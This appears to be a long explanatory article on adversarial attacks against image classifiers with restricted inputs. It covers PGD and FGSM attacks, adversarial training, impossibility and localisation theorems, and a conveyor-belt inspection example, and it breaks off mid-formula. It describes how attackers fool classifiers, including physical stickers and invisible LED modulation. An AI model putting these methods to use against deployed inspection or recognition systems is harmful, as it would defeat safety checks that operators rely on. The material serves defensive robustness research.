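# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers when the input images are restricted

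## What are adversarial perturbations, and what counts as a restricted input distribution?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "stop sign" or "cracked part". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Such a network can label nearly every ordinary picture correctly and still fail on one with an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change an attacker chooses in order to cause a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and people often can't tell it from the original.

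Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates adversarial examples for spam filters to 2004. It dates the modern way of finding them, which follows the classifier's gradients, to 2013, when two research groups arrived at it independently. Much of the work since then has used general collections of photographs, but many classifiers in practical use receive a far narrower range of images, such as parts on a production line or road signs in a handful of colours. Whether that narrower range makes a classifier easier to defend depends on details that need exact definitions.

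### Budgets, threat models and two kinds of accuracy

A computer stores a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to those numbers, measured by a rule called a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

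The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If values are scaled from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 could change a single value by half its range, or every value by a little over 2/255.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, justify measuring size with these norms by assuming that a small enough change leaves the true label the same, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. The norms are a crude model of human eyesight. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but, for most pictures, is a large change in any of these norms.

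The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change and by how much. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, but a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as is usual in cryptography.

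Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack that the threat model allows. Robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute exactly, because that would mean searching every permitted change to every image. Researchers instead measure accuracy under the best attack they have, which gives an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

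The attack therefore has to be tailored to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model. Researchers can attempt an adaptive evaluation and still miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations.

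A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues point out that certificates cover only the particular images that were checked, not new ones.

### Projected gradient descent

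The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each of the 3,072 values, its sign tells whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
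3. Move every value one small step, of size α, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and keep every value between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and perhaps start again from other random points and keep the worst result.

In symbols, one round for an ℓ∞ budget is

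$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where x^t is the picture after t rounds, θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε and stops.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual attack for measuring robustness. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that gradient methods might miss isolated perturbations with higher loss. Their results also show that measured robust accuracy depends on how many steps the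 attack takes. At a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one of their networks scored 56.1% against single-step FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

### Adversarial training

That network came from adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images that the training program regenerates against the current model at each step. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a min-max problem:

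$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the perturbation δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss on image x. The outer minimum is the defender's task of finding weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images and labels from the distribution D. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data. With seven PGD steps per image, this takes roughly eight times the computation of normal training.

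The strength of the inner attack affects how robust the trained network is. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at a large budget, the networks became robust to its narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained with PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 95.2% with normal training to 87.3% for a wide network on CIFAR-10.

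The distribution D sits inside the formula, so the method promises robustness on average over pictures of the kind in the training set. Four image collections come up constantly in this work:

- MNIST: 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and lorries.
- ImageNet: more than a million photographs from the web, usually in 1,000 classes.
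- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark: over 50,000 images of road signs in 43 classes.

Image distributions differ in breadth. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) describes their pixel values as close to binary and those of CIFAR-10 as a more continuous spectrum. Road signs have standard shapes and colours, but appear in different weather and at different distances. ImageNet is the broadest of the four.

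### Restricted inputs and the camera over the conveyor

A restricted input distribution is one whose natural inputs cover only a small, known part of all possible images. Much of this definition depends on "known", which means that the operator can state the limits in advance. Any collection of natural pictures is tiny compared with the set of possible images. The number of different 32 × 32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of those images look like static. ImageNet is also narrow by this standard, but nobody can specify which part of image space it occupies.

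For example, a camera fixed above a conveyor belt might photograph metal brackets for a classifier that labels each one "pass" or "reject". A holder keeps every bracket the same way up, and a lamp lights it at constant brightness. The images differ in the brackets' scratches, cracks and grain, plus a little sensor noise.

Real inspection data come fairly close to this. For *MVTec AD*, Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) photographed fifteen kinds of object and surface with one industrial sensor under "highly controlled illumination". Toothbrushes, capsules and pills were roughly aligned, while screws, metal nuts and hazelnuts lay at random angles. Three categories have only grey-scale images, which are common in industry. The team deliberately changed the lighting for some objects, however, and a successor dataset, MVTec AD 2, includes test images under lighting that may not appear in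 the training images. The operator's list of limits can stop being accurate as lamps age or someone moves the camera.

Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) attacked this kind of system in *Machine Beats Machine*, using PGD to alter some of 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands. The alterations were easily visible, but that matters little on a line where no human looks at the images. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) describes how an attacker could exploit a weakness in the inspection camera and tamper with the data it sends. Every defence in its testbed failed against both FGSM and PGD, so restricting the input images does not by itself protect a classifier.

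### Limits on the data and limits on the attacker

Suppose the top rows of every conveyor frame show bare belt, with brightness values between 198 and 202. This is a data constraint, a limit that natural images satisfy but an attacker may violate. An attacker who can edit the file with a budget of 8/255 can set those pixels as low as 190 or as high as 210, creating patterns that no real belt has produced and that the classifier did not see in training.

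If the software overwrites those rows with a constant grey before classification, or rejects any frame in which their values leave the expected range, the limit becomes an attacker constraint. The system now enforces it on every input, including the attacker's.

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) studies the same step in data other than images. In network traffic, certain flags exist only for one type of connection, so a record that has those flags but a different type cannot be genuine, and a system that checks for this can discard it. On network-intrusion and phishing data, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke such rules, and enforcing the rules raised the models' accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

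An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), found that the rules gave less protection. Attacks that obeyed them still caused misclassification rates above 95%, and an attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features succeeded about half the time. In both papers, the attacker builds the rules into the search, so the results differ on how much protection remains against such an attacker. Sheatsley and colleagues add that images, unlike network records, lack such rules. That seems right for photographs in general, but an engineer might supply some for a fixed camera over a belt.

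Which restrictions constrain an attacker also depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker who can alter the digital file, and whose perturbations aren't limited to a small size, can violate the fixed pose and lighting by submitting an image of a bracket rotated thirty degrees or lit from the wrong side. An attacker who can only put a bracket in the holder can't do this, because the holder sets the bracket's pose and the lamp lights it from the usual side.

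The second attacker still has ways to attack. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) photographed adversarial images with a phone camera before classifying them, and a large fraction still fooled the network. Later physical attacks listed in the table of *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) use patches, stickers, clothing, shadows and light bulbs. On the conveyor, the holder and the lamp would not prevent an attack that uses paint or a sticker on the bracket.

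An attacker may also be able to manipulate the lighting. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) lit objects with LEDs whose modulation people cannot see. Many cheap cameras read a picture row by row, so the modulation appears as stripes in the image. The team chose stripes that made an ImageNet classifier return their target label in up to 84% of attempts. Constant lighting therefore constrains an attacker only if a housing keeps other light out.

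### What real attackers may do

Researchers usually study small, nearly invisible perturbations. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask who would actually need such perturbations. They classify attackers by the inputs each attacker may submit. The last column below applies their scheme to the conveyor.

| Attacker's limit | Example in Gilmer and colleagues | On the conveyor |
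|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change to a given input | They found no convincing case | Alter a stored frame so that an auditor with both copies sees no difference |
| Any change to a given input that keeps its content | Pirate stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter | Make one particular cracked bracket pass, however odd the frame looks |
| Any input that looks genuine | Disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch | Any bracket that a passing worker would take for normal |
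| Any input that carries a payload | Spam, malware | Any defective bracket at all |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone | Anything that opens the "pass" gate |

A supplier who wants to get rid of defective brackets belongs in the fourth row. This supplier can choose among thousands of brackets, does not have to stay close to an original picture, and may succeed just by sending unaltered parts until the classifier errs. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and note that a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier. Cruder methods often suffice too. For example, someone attacking a self-driving car needs less skill to knock over a stop sign than to compute stickers for it.

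Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the budget. They used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had at that time withstood every attack within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1). When they left the digits and their immediate surroundings alone but changed the other background pixels by any amount, robust accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read every digit. An attacker who knew nothing about the network and drew a line across the image at a random angle needed a median of six tries to cause a misclassification. The black background of MNIST is a data constraint in the sense above, since all the natural digits have it, but nothing in the classifier enforced it.

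Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but they defend studying them because the rules are precise enough for steady progress and because a classifier that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. That argument supports small budgets as a minimum test, but it gives no reason to expect that a classifier that passes will hold up on the factory floor.

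The operator of the conveyor needs to answer two questions. The first is whether the fixed camera, holder and lamp can make the classifier harder to fool and, if so, which of these limits must apply to the attacker before they help. The second is why the scores reported for defences, nearly all of them from collections like MNIST and CIFAR-10, so often fail to carry over to the images and attackers that a working system meets.

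## Does a robust classifier exist when the images fill only a small part of image space?

No one can train a robust classifier for the conveyor unless one exists. For some distributions, proofs show that no classifier is robust, even one with perfect clean accuracy. These proofs assume that each class of images spreads over a large part of image space. A restricted input distribution breaks this assumption, and more recent theorems describe what is possible in that case.

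### Concentration of measure

An image of d values, each scaled from 0 to 1, is a point in a cube with d dimensions. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. An attacker who can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε succeeds against any image within ε of a region with a wrong label, so robustness depends on how many images lie that close to a boundary.

In high dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds half the probability, an effect called concentration of measure. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduces it with the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Suppose we paint half of the surface and every point within a distance of 0.1 from that half. On an ordinary globe, the paint covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, it misses fewer than one point in seven million. The isoperimetric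 inequality shows that any other set covering half the sphere grows at least as much when extended by the same distance, so a classifier can't avoid this effect by changing the shape of its boundary.

The version for images in a cube depends on the peak density of a class, U, which is the highest value that its probability density reaches. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class packed into a small part of it has a much larger U. For any classifier, and any class whose label covers at most half the cube, a random image from that class is either already mislabelled or within ε of a wrong label with probability at least

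$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The exponent is the one in Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, which corrects a misprint in the original theorem.)

Changing every value of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε = 1.74, which is small compared with the cube's diagonal of about 55. By the formula, an attacker limited to perturbations of at most this length can defeat any such classifier on all but about seven in a million images from an evenly spread class.

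The same formula applies to the ℓ∞ norm but is nearly useless there, because only values of ε below 1 are of interest, and at ε = 8/255 the formula gives a negative probability. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions of the cube come close to matching the formula, so a better proof could not improve it much. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the outcome depends on where the boundary between the classes lies.

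### Two ways to split the same cube

Ding and colleagues show this with two classification problems on uniformly distributed images. In the first, the label is 1 if the first value in the image is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change the label only for images whose first value lies within ε of 1/2, which make up 2ε of all images, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. The attacker can also change the other 3,071 values, but this doesn't affect the label.

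In the second problem, the label is 1 if the sum of all the values is above d/2. Now every small change counts. With d = 3,072, moving each value by 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96, while the sums of random images have a standard deviation of only 16 around their mean of 1,536. Ding and colleagues prove that the robust error, the share of images that are wrong or attackable, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2},$$

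which is about 92%. The bound is loose, since the proof takes the variance of each value to be 1/4 when a uniform value has 1/12. The correct variance raises it to 97%, and a normal approximation to the sum suggests that only a few images in a billion are safe.

A reversible rearrangement of the cube turns one problem into the other, and the best classifier has zero clean error in both, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal their difference in robustness. The 92% robust error is specific to the classifier that labels every clean image correctly. A classifier that always answers 1 is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is only 50%.

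Ding and colleagues also consider uniform images with ten equally common classes. Even if a classifier has perfect clean accuracy, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can fool it on at least 94% of these images. But when they rounded the pixels of MNIST digits to black or white and trained a network with a certifiable method, they proved that no ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3 could raise its error on the test digits above 3.00%. Handwritten digits are nothing like uniform noise, and the peak density in the first formula helps explain why this difference affects robustness.

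### How quickly the impossibility bound fails

At ε = 1.74, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing once U passes about 146,000. In 3,072 dimensions, a slight restriction on the images is enough to push the density that high. If a class is uniform except that no value falls in the top 0.4% of its range, U is above 200,000. The bare belt in the conveyor frames raises U far more. If the frames are 32 pixels square and the belt fills the top five rows, the 480 values in those rows each use about a fiftieth of their range, which alone pushes U above 10^800.

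A classifier can still be vulnerable when the bound fails. Two classes that both spread over the slightly smaller cube are as easy to attack as two that share the whole cube, because the same proof works after rescaling. Shafahi and colleagues make a similar point about natural images, which are commonly thought to lie on a thin surface in image space, where their density would be infinite. An attacker can first add a little random noise to move the images off the surface, and the argument then applies to the resulting thicker set.

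They also tested whether high resolution itself makes classifiers easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the ℓ2 budget at which every possible classifier fails grows by a factor of b. The ℓ2 length of the images grows by the same factor, so enlargement doesn't change the difficulty of the problem. Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks matched the theorem. The budget needed to fool them doubled when the image width increased from 28 to 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112.

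MNIST images scaled to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images (3,136 and 3,072), and both datasets have ten classes. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this largely to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which would give the classes a lower peak density. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and the team could not measure U for either.

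Other researchers have estimated from real images how much of the vulnerability is unavoidable. Any classifier with some clean error is wrong in some region of image space, and an attacker succeeds on every image within ε of that region. The fewest images are vulnerable when the errors lie where few other images are nearby. A search on CIFAR-10 using the method of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) found a region that would leave 18.1% of images open to an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered the figure to 6.3%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was wrong on more than half of the images at that budget, and concentration of measure can't account for most of that gap. But the 6.3% is for a hypothetical classifier built from the true labels, and the 2021 paper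 leaves open whether any training method could learn it.

### Localised distributions

A class can escape the impossibility bound by occupying very little volume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that in a certain sense it must do so if a robust classifier is to exist. They define a distribution q as (C, ε, δ)-localised (they say "concentrated") if there is a set S of images with

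$$q(S) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-d\varepsilon}.$$

All but a fraction δ of the class lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

Their theorem applies to images scaled to lie inside a ball of radius 1, away from its edge, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-localised, where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class is (C, ε, Kδ)-localised, where C is now the volume of the largest such region.

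The proof has three steps:

1. The robust error is an average over classes, so at least one class has a robust error of δ or less. Let A be the region with that class's label.
2. An image is safe if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside A. The safe images therefore form a core, which is what remains of A after removing an outer layer of thickness ε. The core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
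3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits the size of the core. It concerns the set formed by adding every point of one set to every point of another, and it states that the d-th root of the new set's volume is at least the sum of the d-th roots of the original volumes. The core plus a ball of radius ε fits inside A, and A fits inside the ball of radius 1. Together these facts give

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\text{core}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^d\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-d\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

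Removing an outer layer 1% of the radius thick takes away about 3% of an orange's volume, but it leaves only about four parts in 10^14 of the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. A classifier can be robust only if nearly all of a class lies in the core that remains.

Localisation is therefore necessary, but it is a weak condition. Pal, Vidal and Sulam, who introduced the word "localised", illustrate it in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) with a uniform distribution on a smaller cube of side a. If a is 0.9, the small cube has less than 10^−140 of the volume of the full one in 3,072 dimensions, so the distribution is extremely localised. It also shows concentration of measure as strongly as the full cube does when distance is the number of pixels that differ, so a class can have both properties.

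The degree of localisation implied by the 2023 theorem also depends on the classifier. If 95% of a collection's pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of only 5%, but the existence of such a classifier implies almost nothing about the pictures. Pal and colleagues argue that natural photographs are localised because people recognise them reliably despite small perturbations. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how localised photographs are, because the values of ε and δ for human vision are unknown.

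### Why the classes must also lie apart

Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, or even an accurate one, because all the classes might occupy the same small set. The conveyor images come close to this, because the fixed camera, holder and lamp confine the "pass" and "reject" frames to almost the same minute part of image space. For example, the bare belt in the top rows adds nothing to the distance between an image of a sound bracket and an image of a cracked one.

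Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class's images, and at most a share γ of the class's images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. If both conditions hold, a classifier exists with a robust error of at most δ + γ. This classifier gives label k to every point within ε of S_k, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a nearest-neighbour rule that assigns an image to the class with the nearest set. The 2024 paper extends the result from ℓ2 to any measure of distance.

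This proof relies only on the separation between the sets, not on their volume. Volume matters only because large sets in a high-dimensional space are almost inevitably close to one another.

The factor of two in 2ε arises because the attacker can start from either side. An image halfway between two frames of different classes that are 2ε apart is within ε of both, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. A gap of only ε is not enough in general, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a cleverer construction might need no more than that. If two tight clusters from different classes lie 1.5ε apart, no classifier can be robust on both.

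Whether the conveyor images are separated depends on the norm. Suppose that a hairline crack darkens ten pixels by 77 levels out of 255 in each colour, and that sound metal never shows such marks. The ℓ2 distance between the cracked frame and the same frame without the crack is about 1.65. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.83 can reach the midpoint from either frame, so no classifier can be robust on both. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change each colour value by at most 8 levels, which is too little to reach the midpoint of a 77-level gap, so the separation condition holds for this pair.

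Limits that differ between classes are more useful than limits that all classes share. In one example from the 2023 paper, the first value of every class 1 image is very close to zero and the other values are uniform. In class 2, the second value is the one close to zero. Each class therefore fills a thin slab of image space, and an attacker can confuse only the images near where the two slabs cross. The robust error is at most about 2ε in any number of dimensions.

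These constructions and the theorem behind them are consistent with the impossibility results, which require a moderate peak density. Pal and colleagues demonstrate this on the sphere, where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues also depends on the peak density. They put class 1 inside a small cap, within an angle of 0.1 radians from a fixed point, and spread class 2 evenly over the rest. The density of class 1 rises without limit towards the centre of the cap, so that the images are evenly distributed by distance from the centre. Because the peak density is infinite, the impossibility bound no longer rules out a robust classifier, and a flat cut along the edge of the cap gives one. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only a tenth of class 1 across the cut.

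The rising density is essential. If class 1 filled the same cap evenly in 100 dimensions, all but about three images in 100,000 would lie within 0.01 of the edge. So a class can fit into a tiny region and still be almost entirely exposed if most of its images lie near the region's edge.

To apply the theorem to a real task, an engineer would need to find the sets S_k and measure the distances between them. Emmanouilidis and colleagues note that the theorem gives no method for either. Pal and colleagues made the calculation for the CIFAR-10 test images, treating them as the entire distribution, and obtained budgets at which a robust classifier must exist. Their result covers only that finite collection, and new photographs might fall in the gaps between those images.

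### The same photographs at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how localisation and vulnerability change together. Earlier comparisons across resolutions had used either different subjects, such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, or artificial enlargement. This team took high-resolution images and shrank them, so that each collection showed the same content at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. They used three collections:

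- VegSeed: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30: 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of food.
- ResynthDB: 17,411 AI-generated pictures, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

For every collection and resolution, they trained each of four types of network in four ways: normally, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training. This gave 192 networks.

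To estimate localisation, they drew a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{d}.$$

A larger λ means a more localised class, and e^−λ is the typical width of the box in one direction. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels, so the typical width fell from 0.45 to about 0.05. The calculation stops at 96 pixels because it needs more images than dimensions. Images of that size have 27,648 dimensions, and the team had to create flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies to reach 30,000 images per class. With so few images per dimension, the calculated box is probably too small, which may explain part of the rise in λ. Most of the rise is probably real, since neighbouring pixels tend to be more alike in a larger version of a photograph.

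They then attacked each network with a form of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes, and recorded the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the most robust network at each resolution. The last two columns convert the published figures into more familiar units.

| Collection | Average λ, 32 → 96 pixels | Typical change per value (levels of 255), 64 → 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 pixels |
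|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 → 2.91 | 6.6 → 1.7 | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 → 2.27 | 4.5 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 → 2.70 | 2.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 → 1.2 |

As resolution increased, the classes became more localised, but the attacks became easier in that each value needed to change less. The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and more than 20 for ResynthDB. The ℓ2 length of the perturbation grew because the larger images have about 39 times as many values. Under a fixed ℓ2 budget, the high-resolution networks would therefore appear slightly more robust. Change per value is the fairer comparison here because enlarging an image does not affect it, and it is closer to what a person would notice.

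The impossibility theorem can't explain the trend. With the measured values of λ, its bound guarantees successful attacks only if the attacker can change each pixel value by roughly half its range or more, but the real attacks needed changes of at most a few levels.

Localisation does not predict which collection is hardest to attack either. ResynthDB has the most localised classes of the three at 64 pixels, yet it was the easiest to attack. Its classes differ only in faint traces left by the generators, so they probably lie very close together. Much of the localisation is also common to all classes. In VegSeed at 96 pixels, the whole collection has a λ of 2.31, compared with an average of 2.91 for single classes. As with the conveyor, localisation that every class shares does not help separate them.

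Forcing one particular wrong label required only 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted attack, averaged over target labels. For VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 at 64 pixels to about 2.3 at 400. The team also proved that the extra change needed vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but the proof assumes a bounded peak density, which their own measurements contradict.

### From existence to training

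Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks causes the trend. Their figures suggest that more robust classifiers exist at high resolution than those training produced. A program could average each 4 × 4 block of a 256-pixel image and pass the resulting 64-pixel image to the network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a mean squared change to fool this combination as to fool the small network alone. On the published figures, that is between about 4 and 11 times the change that fooled the best networks trained directly on 256-pixel images. Those networks had all the information needed to classify images the same way, but they didn't learn to. The combination would lose some clean accuracy, since networks at low resolution were usually less accurate. Its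 advantage would also shrink if a stronger attack broke the small network more easily than PGD did.

Pal and colleagues think that natural image classes are probably well separated, since a small perturbation doesn't turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. But they also think the sets of dog and cat pictures may have such complicated shapes that a network learns only a rough approximation of them, which works for ordinary pictures but not against an attacker.

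Theorists have proved that for some artificial problems, a robust classifier exists but is hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes problems in which a limited number of examples is enough to identify the robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that learns from averages over the data instead of individual examples can find it. An accurate but fragile classifier is easy to learn for the same problems. These proofs do not establish that classifying photographs, or brackets on a belt, is such a problem.

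## Why can training on narrow data leave a network easy to attack?

Training adjusts a network's weights using the training images, so the network learns only about the ways those images differ. An off-distribution direction (many papers say "off-manifold") is a direction in pixel space along which natural images do not vary. On the conveyor, making one belt pixel lighter and its neighbour darker moves the image in such a direction, and how the network's output changes as a result has no effect on clean accuracy. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that even a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on the data can have adversarial examples if the data do not fill the space.

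When input images are restricted, many directions in input space lead away from the data distribution. A network that ignored all these directions would be safe from attacks along them, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a network because the weights start out random.

### Weights that training never changes

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons. Neuron i multiplies the d values of the image x by its own d weights, w_i, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes the sum on. Otherwise it outputs zero. (This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) The network then combines the neurons using output weights u_i, and the sign of the total gives one of two labels:

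$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

For a single training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = c_i\, x,$$

where c_i is one number that depends on the loss and the output weight, and is zero if the neuron is inactive. Every update is therefore a multiple of a training image. If the seventh value is zero in all the images, every update to the seventh weight is zero too, and after a million steps that weight still has its random starting value. The same is true of any direction at right angles to all the training images.

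These leftover weights do no harm on natural images, which give them nothing to multiply. An attacker can supply the missing input.

Suppose the conveyor software subtracts the average frame before classification, which is common practice, and the sensor noise is negligible. The 480 belt values are then always zero, and each neuron's 480 belt weights stay at their random initial values. Without the subtraction, the belt values are all 200, and each update changes all of a neuron's belt weights by the same amount. Training therefore changes these weights in only one direction, which corresponds to the overall brightness of the belt, and leaves the other 479 directions unchanged.

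### How much the leftover weights matter

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyzes this kind of network when the training images lie in a flat subspace P of d − ℓ dimensions, leaving ℓ independent off-distribution directions. The first-layer weights start as random normal numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice. Each output weight is set randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed, so gradient descent trains only the first layer.

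For any image x₀ in P, they proved that the part of the output's gradient that points outside P has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}},$$

where k is the number of neurons active on x₀. This holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. The reasoning is short. Outside P, the gradient is the sum of the leftover weights of the k active neurons, each multiplied by ±1/√m. Each neuron contributes ℓ random numbers with variance 1/d, so the squared length of the sum is about kℓ/(md), and the theorem allows a factor of two for bad luck.

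If half the neurons are active, the bound is 0.16 when off-distribution directions make up a tenth of the total (ℓ/d = 0.1) and 0.47 when they make up nine tenths. Narrower data therefore triple the minimum slope available to an attacker. The 480 belt values alone would give a bound of 0.20.

A steep slope at an image doesn't guarantee a nearby wrong label, because neurons switch on and off as the image changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore also constructed a perturbation that works. To turn a positive output negative, they add up the leftover weights of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a step in the combined direction raises the input of the negative neurons and lowers that of the positive ones. The label changes within an ℓ2 distance of

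$$8\sqrt{2}\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

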